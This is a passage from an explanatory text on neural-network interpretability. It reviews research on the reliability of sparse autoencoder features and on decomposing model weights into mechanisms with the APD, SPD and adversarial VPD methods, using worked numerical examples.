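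The small dictionary in the previous section shows how this can happen, since it could rebuild (5, 3) exactly from either P and Q or R and P. A dictionary with thousands of latents has many such alternatives. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss function with many local optima. Training runs that start from different weights settle in different optima.

How much dictionaries trained with different seeds overlap depends on the method. ReLU SAEs with the standard penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. More data may not help, since functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Paulo and Belrose conclude that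 a dictionary is a useful way to divide activations, but not a list of the features a model truly uses. That would be enough for SHIFT, which needs only one dictionary that separates gender from profession. But a dictionary can't certify that a model lacks some feature, because training with another seed might have found it.

### Latents in untrained networks

If descriptions of latents reflect what a model has learned, they should fit much worse for an untrained model. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of each with random weights. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

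A language model scored the latents. It wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other text activated the latent. In many settings, latents from trained and random models had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures showed much the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that a random network still gives the same word roughly the same activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and "responds to the word 'lion'" accurately describes it. Heap and colleagues tested this by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected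 if latents there represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

The SAEs learned different things from trained models than from random ones, but the usual scores did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues also note that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since even a random network can perform a simple computation such as passing on the identity of a word. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that automated scores did distinguish the two. The sparsity of connections that Farnik and colleagues measured also differs between trained and random models.

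A later test randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts frozen. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values, and training could change only the rules for activating them. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

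| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen directions are less random than the name implies, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each one turn 37 degrees from its starting direction. A latent that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is very high in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Fully frozen directions are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction (0.58) and at changing facts (0.57 to 0.62). But in at least one setting they matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, a few are likely to correlate with any given concept by chance.

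Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the plain top-k SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one found only 3. When a few features were common and most were rare, as in real text, top-k found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

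These results show that an SAE can reconstruct well and still find the wrong directions. They don't show that this always happens, since one kind of SAE nearly solved the first version of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that new designs should have to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

### Several explanations of one network

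SAEs trained from different seeds might disagree only because SAEs are hard to train. Or the criteria themselves may allow several answers, in which case even perfect optimisation wouldn't guarantee agreement. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether interpretability's criteria do this. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, on tasks such as exclusive or (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). At every stage they found several perfect answers:

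- Different circuits in one network reproduced all its outputs.
- The neurons of a single circuit had several consistent interpretations.
- More than one algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.
- The same algorithm fitted perfectly in more than one place.

A two-neuron network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, its neurons compute u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1), and it outputs "true" if u − 2v is above 0.5.

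| Inputs | u | v | u − 2v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| One true | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

One reading that fits every row is that u represents "at least one is true" (any value above 0), v represents "both are true", and the output combines them. Another that fits every row is that u already represents "exactly one is true" (the value 1, but not 0 or 2), and the output copies it.

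An intervention can decide between these readings. If we run the network with one true input but take u from a run with two true inputs, then u is 2 and v is 0, so the network answers "true", as the first reading predicts. The second predicts "false". But Méloux and colleagues found that such swaps don't always single out one algorithm. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, two different exclusive-or algorithms passed every swap test.

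Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a language model. But larger networks have many more possible explanations, so there is little reason to expect the ambiguity to disappear with size. The researchers also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict what the model will do or help someone change it, several may be good enough.

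*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 100 tests of noise produce about five false positives. Similarly, the paper reports that some activations in a BERT model with random weights correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

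A correction for multiple tests removes that example, but it can't make an explanation unique. The paper therefore asks researchers to specify three things: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the measure of error. If even the lowest risk is high, the researchers have considered the wrong kinds of explanation. If several explanations share the lowest risk, the task isn't identifiable, and they should report all of them instead of whichever one their software returned.

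When many explanations fit the same observations, as with SAEs, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they accept, for example by requiring simplicity. They need more informative interventions if the ambiguity arises because a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, as with the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

The paper also recommends running the same method on alternatives, such as randomised networks, and comparing each finding with the results. Suppose a researcher analyses 20 random networks, and 3 score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (3 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.19, so the score is weak evidence that the method found something learned. If none score as well, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

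Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and two incompatible explanations may both pass it. A more basic objection is that a network implements a particular algorithm, whatever researchers can prove about it. The paper replies that anyone who believes this still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would judge explanations only by their usefulness, which avoids the question of uniqueness but still requires controls, because a useless explanation can do well on a benchmark that lacks them.

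### Comparisons on known concepts

Several benchmarks have measured usefulness directly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues includes a test of how well different units match a known variable, such as the order of the names in an indirect-object sentence. A method can transform a model's activations in any way, but must then select the parts that carry the variable. Interchange interventions test that selection. The tasks also include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the indirect-object task has a private test set with names that don't appear in the public data.

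Distributed alignment search did best, which is unsurprising because it trains on examples of the variable, while the SAE's directions are fixed before anyone chooses the variable. This difference doesn't explain why SAE latents did no better than plain neurons, as the first section reported, because the neurons (here, the coordinates of any hidden vector) weren't trained on those examples either.

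Two other results from 2025 were unfavourable. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested how well methods detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Prompting was the best way to steer, and the difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best ways to detect it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than linear classifiers trained directly on the activations, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that SAEs underperform in applications.

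In all three comparisons, researchers knew what they were looking for, and the best methods could use that knowledge. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommend a different use in their title, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". The SHIFT experiment fits this advice. A linear classifier for gender would need gender labels, and someone would first have to suspect that gender was the problem. With latents, the researchers could notice the problem by reading through the circuit. The benchmarks are therefore evidence against SAEs as tools for detection and control, but weaker evidence about their value for exploration.

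### Why good features can have misleading connections

Even a perfect dictionary might not be enough to explain how a model computes. Researchers also want to read the connections between features, which Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026).

Researchers trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and a transcoder with 4,096 latents to replace its MLP. They then calculated the direct connections, or virtual weights, between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. For example, the virtual weight from one token to another is how much the first raises the second's score as the next token through the direct path that bypasses attention and the MLP. There are about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the transformer.

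The model can't set the direct weights from token to token independently. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are 16.8 million of these virtual weights, but they all pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions and depend on only 2.1 million learned numbers. Strengthening a useful connection unavoidably changes others. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

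In one example, the model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN", however, is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the weights would mistake this connection for something the model had learned.

The researchers use two scores to recognise such cases. The first, effectiveness, measures how much a weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. It is an estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that affects the score of one token, it is

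effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. A large weight has little effect if other parts of the model make its token very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 13,000 times as much.

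The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive for weights that improve predictions and negative for weights that worsen them. For example, removing the weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.21 when a different token comes next and raises it by 0.79 when that token comes next. The weight is therefore helpful only if the token comes next more than 21% of the time.

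The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight from "IN" goes to "T", and the second most effective goes to "E". Some large weights were helpful, such as those from a latent for Chinese text to the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters. But a latent for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these were ineffective or harmful.

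Across the model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Weights of middling effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones, so the effectiveness score can't completely separate the two. Helpfulness can separate them, but measuring it takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and its average helpfulness is close to zero.

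Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse model that people could read. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, did serious damage. A better way to score the weights probably wouldn't help much, because almost half the weights in a random sample had positive helpfulness. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total benefit, which is about 8 million connections for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

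The transcoder's imperfections can't fully explain the misleading connections. Some of its latents responded to several unrelated things, but the weight from "IN" to "utions" is misleading even though it involves no latent and directly joins two tokens, which are as easy to interpret as any unit could be.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser if it were described in other units. If it handles tokens partly by language or part of speech, a few connections between those groups could replace thousands between individual tokens, much as the small matrix W was simpler when described with A and B than with its rows. Components learned from the weights might be such units, but they also interact through the residual stream, so the researchers expect similar interference between them.

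## Learning components of the weights: the first two methods

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed splitting a network's weights instead of its activations. Some of them later continued the work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The motive, according to Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, is that researchers are still better at interpreting the information that flows through a network than at understanding the machinery itself. A dictionary of latents describes that information, not the weights, which are the machinery.

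Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the fact that training writes whatever a network learns into its weights. All the weights together form one long list of numbers, or a single vector. A mechanism can then be another vector of the same length, with an entry for every weight in the network. Such a vector can draw on any combination of neurons, heads and layers, and the idea applies to any architecture. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, but one vector could still contain all of it. On a text that doesn't use the fact, subtracting this vector from the weights should leave the output unchanged. (Braun had earlier led the work on end-to-end sparse autoencoders.)

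### Three aims and the shortest description

There are endlessly many ways to write the weights as a sum, so Braun and colleagues set three aims:

- **Parameter faithfulness:** the components sum to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses little machinery, which in practice means few layers and matrices of low rank.

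The last two follow from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the account that takes the fewest bits to write down. Suppose there are C components, and someone wants to record how strongly each one influenced the output on a particular input, with α bits for each number. A full list takes Cα bits. If only a few components had any influence, it is shorter to list those alone and spend log₂C bits on a label for each. A component of rank r counts as r rank-one pieces that share a label, so

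description length = sum over active components of (log₂C + α · r).

The first term grows with the number of active components and the second with their total rank. Parameter faithfulness is a separate condition that ties the description to the actual network.

With 1,024 components and 8 bits per number, a full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of ten active rank-one components takes 180. The same formula can be used to decide when to merge two rank-one components. If an input needs both, they take 36 bits separately and 26 when merged. If it needs only one, that component takes 18 bits separately, but the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the average description if more than four ninths of the inputs that need either component need both. A larger α raises this threshold, so the researcher's choice of α determines how finely the method divides the network. The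 derivation records one number for every rank of a component, but the method calculates a single influence for the whole component.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Like L0, this description length changes in jumps, so attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) minimises smoother substitutes. Every component P is a complete set of weights for the network, and each training step has four parts:

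1. Add up all the components and penalise the squared difference between the sum and the original weights.
2. Run the original network and estimate each component's influence on the output, called its attribution.
3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, run the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise the rank of the components kept.

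APD uses gradients to calculate each component's attribution. For each output, it multiplies the gradient with respect to each weight by the component's value for that weight, then adds up the products. This sum estimates how much the output would change without the component. The attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over all outputs. To choose which components to keep, APD ranks them across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number of components kept per input and need not be a whole number.

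For the rank, APD uses singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one parts that singular value decomposition returns. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The penalty adds up the singular values after raising each to a power p below 1, which favours one large value over several small ones. With p = 0.5, two values of 1 cost 2, while a single value of 2 costs 1.41. The complete loss is

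loss = ‖weights − sum of all P‖² + β · D(original output, output with top-k components) + α · (rank penalty on the top-k components),

where D is a measure of difference such as squared error or KL divergence.

In a layer without a nonlinearity, such as the matrix W from the first section, a component's attribution is the typical size of its own output. On the input (1, 1), A scores 4 and B scores 0, and on (1, −1) A scores 0 and B scores 2. Keeping only the higher-scoring component gives the right output for both inputs. This fails on (1, −1) for the deceptive split into C, D and the filler E. D alone would give the right output, but it scores only 2, while C and E score 4 each because they produce large outputs that cancel. APD would keep C or E and get (4, 4) or (−4, −4) instead of (2, −2).

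Attributions are only estimates, so the kept components might still reach the right output by a different computation. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the components to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations. But an exact match may be the wrong target, because theories of superposition predict that unused mechanisms add some noise that a later nonlinearity removes. The researchers had no principled way to decide how closely to match the activations.

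### Random masks and causal importance

APD has three practical problems. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a language model. Slopes can also be misleading. An attention head that puts nearly all its attention on one token barely responds to small changes, so the slopes are close to zero even if removing the weights behind that attention would change the output completely.

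In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced all three elements in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which saves a great deal of memory. For a test network with 100,000 weights across two matrices, APD used 130 components, which would take 13 million numbers to store in full, while SPD's 200 subcomponents take 210,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still represent mechanisms in superposition. SPD needs no rank penalty, because each subcomponent already has the lowest possible rank.

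SPD also learns which subcomponents each input needs. For each input, it gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is the minimum fraction of the subcomponent that must be kept. At g = 1 none of it can be removed, at g = 0.95 up to 5% can, and at g = 0 any amount can. Measuring g directly would require testing every combination of ablations, so SPD trains a very small neural network for each subcomponent to predict g from how strongly the input lies along that subcomponent's input direction.

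In each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere from g to 1. Training minimises

loss = ‖weights − sum of subcomponents‖² + β₁ · D(original output, output with every matrix masked) + β₂ · D(original output, output with one matrix masked at a time) + β₃ · (sum of gᵖ).

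Without the last term, training could set every g to 1, and the masks would never remove anything. The term for one matrix at a time has nearly the same optimum as the term for all of them, but gives a less noisy signal.

Applying the masks to W shows why they are random. On (1, 1), A has an importance of 1 and B has an importance of 0. B produces (0, 0) on this input, so the output is (4, 4) whatever its mask is. With the deceptive split, C has an importance of 1 while D and E have an importance of 0, and the output is

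(4 + 2(m_D − m_E), 4 − 2(m_D − m_E)).

If D and E were always switched off completely, this would be exactly (4, 4), and training would have no reason to reject the split. With random masks of 0.9 for D and 0.2 for E, it is (5.4, 2.6). The average squared error over all masks is 4/3, and the only way to remove it is to raise both importances to 1, which makes three parts active instead of one. (E has rank two, so SPD would really need two subcomponents for it, but the problem is the same.)

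Random masks also help training. Under APD, only the kept components receive a gradient from the output error, whereas under SPD nearly every subcomponent does, because even one with an importance of 0 is partly present most of the time. Training can therefore correct an importance that was wrongly set to 0.

A subcomponent can have a causal importance of 1 even though the output would survive without it. This can happen when a second mechanism takes over after the first is removed, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit. Random sampling also covers only a small share of the possible combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues later pointed out that no application of SPD had measured the error under ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

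### Tests on toy networks

Researchers tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each column of its matrix stores one feature, so the expected components are the individual columns.

The triangle example shows why a column can be removed when its feature is absent. If only the first feature is present, the second column contributes −0.5 to the second output, or −0.5m when its mask is m. The ReLU turns either number into zero.

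The table gives the cosine similarity between the learned components and the columns, and the components' lengths divided by the columns' lengths. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length | SPD: cosine | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
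| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions but made the components 7–11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the rank penalty was partly responsible, since it rewards smaller singular values. The components must still add up to the original matrix, so the others have to make up for whatever one loses, and each ends up with traces of several mechanisms. SPD avoids this conflict by penalising the importances instead of the singular values. It also needed less tuning. APD worked on the smallest network only after the researchers changed how it calculated attributions, and that change didn't help elsewhere.

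The experiments in the last two rows test feature splitting. The researchers inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, between the compression of the features and their expansion. A transcoder trained on such a layer can keep adding narrower latents to make its description sparser. Components of the weights can't multiply like this if they have to add up to the matrix. In the smaller network, SPD used two subcomponents for the identity matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two, although it had 20 available.

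### More functions than neurons

A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. Most inputs are zero at any one time. The network has fewer neurons than functions to compute, and it spreads each function over several neurons.

APD found components that each computed one of the functions. To check that they were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random. The error usually rose little if the components for the active inputs remained, and rose sharply if they were removed. But some components also computed part of a second function, so removing them sometimes damaged an apparently unrelated output.

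The choice of k was partly responsible. One input is active on average, which suggests k = 1, but the number varies between batches. More components learned two functions at k = 1, while some functions were spread over several components at k = 1.28, the value used in the main experiment. Knowing the average was therefore not enough to get a clean decomposition.

SPD split the first MLP matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and these used the neurons in almost the same proportions as the original network. APD had divided the second matrix into about 100 components, one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were all active on every input. Together they amount to a single component of rank 50 that carries all the results back to the residual stream.

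*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that APD was wrong because k was poorly chosen. The evidence is that SPD's components reproduce the original computation more cleanly and fit a theory of superposition better. But Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledge that they hadn't known which answer to expect, so this part of the test had no known correct answer. SPD also splits the second matrix into roughly one part per function if β₃ is too high. The importances then fall well below 1 and the reconstruction error rises. Both are reasons to reject that setting, and researchers could also check for them on a network they don't understand.

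The researchers then spread the neurons over several layers. With two layers, APD found components that crossed both, but more of them mixed two functions. SPD handled two layers, and three layers with 51 neurons and 102 functions, where APD struggled. SPD's results still varied with the random starting point, and in the two-layer network the learned parts made the neurons' contributions slightly too large. The researchers couldn't explain why. Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the subcomponents into mechanisms that cross layers. The researchers could see the right groups in these tests because they knew the functions.

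Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand in which every neuron served just one of four functions. The network should have been easy to divide, but small changes in the settings led to very different results. The decomposition they published was the best of many runs, and it still assigned some weights to the wrong function.

Success on these networks is no evidence that language models consist of separable mechanisms. The toy tasks were already collections of separate functions, and their inputs switched on independently of each other. The researchers could also adjust the settings until the expected mechanisms appeared. For larger models, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests other checks instead, such as whether each token in the vocabulary gets its own component in the embedding matrix, or whether the method returns an identity matrix inserted into a language model as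 one high-rank component. These checks can expose bad settings, but a method could pass them and still divide the rest of the model wrongly.

### A toy transformer and GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to text-like sequences. In a transformer, whether a subcomponent matters at one position can depend on other positions. For example, in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what follows "manager", but a predictor that sees only the word itself must give both the same importance. Christensen and Smith therefore gave the importance predictor a small attention layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses larger predictors, transformers with four or five layers, on models as large as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

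Their first test was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each sequence contained a special token twice, at a random position and at the end, and the model had to repeat the token that followed the first occurrence. It can do this in two steps. In the first layer, the token after the special token attends to it and records that the special token came before. In the second layer, the special token at the end attends to the token with this record and copies its identity.

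SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent for each matrix involved, except the one that carries the token's identity in the second layer, where it used 11. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The output closely matched the original, with a KL divergence of only 0.0001, but the first layer's attention patterns did not. Their KL divergence was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, since only one position's attention in the first layer matters for the answer.

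Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model goes unused, and training can write a new mechanism into the unused weights instead of finding the existing one. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could simply output "golf". To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at each step. A shortcut in one layer is then absent at some steps, and when it is present, it has to work with the original weights of other layers.

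The result had 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were specific to one athlete: two responded to parts of Bryant's name and one to "Woods". When the researchers suppressed one athlete's directions in the original weights, the model gave that athlete's sport a much lower probability, with little effect on the other athlete. They also tested the edits on 100 other facts to check that the effect extended beyond the two training sentences. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the link from Woods to golf, not the link from golf to Woods.

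The edits are good evidence that these directions matter for the two facts, but weaker evidence about the other 93 subcomponents or how the model recalls facts in general. A decomposition trained on two sentences needs to separate only what differs between them. The count of 96 may also leave out some of the attention computation, because a head with no active subcomponents still runs and spreads its attention evenly over the text.

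### Do the weights of separate mechanisms add up?

APD and SPD both assume that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms, and that the mechanisms an input needs still work when the others are removed. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. It can fail even if suitable weights exist for every subset of mechanisms. For example, one set of weights might perform only the first mechanism, another only the second, and a third both, without the first two sets adding up to the third.

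A single neuron can show the difference. Suppose it has two inputs, a and b, that never occur together, and an output weight of 1.

| Weights | Reads a | Reads b | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| For handling a alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| For handling b alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum doubles every output, but the weights add up correctly if the last weight becomes a third component, which is necessary whenever a or b is present. Handling a then takes two components, one of them shared with b. SPD's decomposition of the second MLP matrix has the same form, with one component that served all 100 functions.

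Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, has questioned whether trained networks meet the condition. One of his examples is a matrix that multiplies everything by 5, in a network that stores three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. If each feature gets its own rank-one component, which multiplies that feature's direction by 5, the three components add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. Scaling the components down corrects the sum, but each one alone then multiplies its feature by less than 5.

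No other choice of three components would work either. The first component would have to give zero on the second and third features, so that it could be removed when only one of those is present. Those two features' directions span the whole plane, so a matrix that gives zero on both gives zero everywhere. Heimersheim agrees with APD's result that this matrix is a single component, so the example doesn't refute the assumption, but it does show that a network can have several features without a separate weight component for each.

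His broader concern is that when a neuron receives many inputs, what it does with one depends on the others. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1). When b is 1, it outputs any positive a unchanged. If the weight for b is removed, it outputs nothing until a exceeds 1. The weights would therefore have to be rather special for the neuron's mechanisms to work independently. Heimersheim also finds the clearest successes unconvincing, because each weight in those networks belongs to only one mechanism, which makes the division trivial.

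The defence is mainly theoretical. Researchers have worked out how to pack many small circuits into one larger network so that their weights add up to the network's weights, with only small errors. In the construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons, and the main source of error is signals leaking from active circuits into inactive ones. Braun and colleagues also argue that a network can't have more mechanisms than weights, even though it can have more features than dimensions. For example, a matrix with four entries can't hold a hundred independent mechanisms. Requiring the components to add up to the weights therefore shouldn't exclude any real mechanisms.

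These constructions show that a network could compute many things in superposition and still satisfy the assumption, but not that training produces such networks. The 50-neuron network had seemed to be a trained example. Braun and colleagues already doubted that it computed in superposition in the usual sense, and a later analysis, cited in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, concluded that it probably doesn't. They consider it an empirical question whether the assumption holds for larger networks. A bad decomposition of a language model wouldn't show that the assumption is false, because poorly chosen training settings can produce one even when the assumption holds.

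## Training components to survive worst-case ablation

Random masks were enough to find the mechanisms of toy networks but not those of language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, they could still ablate supposedly unneeded parts in ways that made the output worse than a random guess. In spring 2026 they published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging ablations during training and trains the parts to withstand them. They tested it on the four-layer transformer described in the first section.

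### Why every combination must be removable

VPD keeps the rank-one subcomponents and causal importances of the earlier method. It also keeps the requirement that any combination of the parts an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly, with almost no change to the output.

Removing all the unneeded parts together would be a weaker test, and the lookup table from the first section passes it. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so it turns every input x into 3x, and there are 100 training inputs. The lookup table has 100 components, each equal to 3 and reserved for one input, plus a filler of −297 that brings the total back to 3. On any training input, one component has an importance of 1, while the other 99 and the filler have an importance of 0. With all the unneeded parts removed, the output is exactly 3x, only one part is active, and the full set of parts still sums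 to the weight. But if a second component stays in, the output is 6x, and if the filler stays in instead, the output is −294x.

In this case, the invented components do equal the real weight. But in a network with millions of weights, they could be unrelated to the real weights, because many different settings give the right output on any one text.

The stricter standard also lets researchers combine explanations. If the first component explains the first input and the second component explains the second, an explanation of both inputs should contain both components. But in the lookup table, the two together turn x into 6x, which is wrong for both inputs. In a decomposition that meets the standard, adding the parts needed for one text doesn't disturb the output on another. Researchers could then explain single texts first and combine those explanations to cover whole kinds of behaviour.

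Nobody can test every combination, so the method has to sample them. Suppose two parts add +5 and −5 to an output, and both have importance 0. Removing both changes nothing. If masks m₁ and m₂ set how much of each part remains, the output changes by 5(m₁ − m₂). With independent random masks between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is 25 · (1/12 + 1/12) = 25/6, or about 4.2. The worst masks keep one part whole and remove the other, which gives a squared error of 25.

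Random masks can detect this pair, but they are much less sensitive to an error spread over many parts. Suppose 50 parts each add 0.1 and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Under random masks the changes mostly cancel, and the mean squared error is only 0.08. Removing only the 50 negative parts gives a squared error of 25. A language model has thousands of unneeded parts at every position, so random sampling will almost never produce such a combination.

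### How the adversary chooses its masks

The earlier method sets each mask to g + (1 − g) · r, where g is the importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. VPD's adversary instead chooses r by gradient ascent. It measures the KL divergence between the original output and the masked output, changes every r slightly in the direction that increases the divergence, moves any value outside the range back to 0 or 1, and repeats.

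An adversary that could choose new masks for every text would be too strict. In theories of superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output, and the 100 small parts above could be noise of this kind. An adversary working on a single text could always remove the negative ones, so all 100 would have to be counted as necessary, which would make the explanation much longer and no more useful.

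Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the adversary to use the same masks on many texts, so that systematic faults still cause large errors but noise mostly doesn't. If the signs of the noise vary independently from text to text, removing the same 50 parts on another text gives an expected squared error of 0.5 instead of 25. But removing one of a pair of parts that add +5 and −5 on every text still gives the full 25.

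In evaluation, the adversary starts with new masks on each batch and uses one set for all the texts in it. Training uses a scheme that takes less compute. Each slot in the batch and each position in the text has its own values of r, which carry over from one batch to the next, and the adversary updates them three times per training step. Because the texts change with every batch, the adversary has little chance to tune its masks to any one text. This scheme isn't guaranteed to work, because the adversary could get stuck on harmless masks while the decomposition develops faults elsewhere, so evaluation starts with new masks.

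### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Frequent use of the same subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

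The second loss keeps training from stalling early and from focusing on the worst case so much that the average gets worse. At each step, both reconstruction losses mask a random selection of the model's matrices, from one to all of them.

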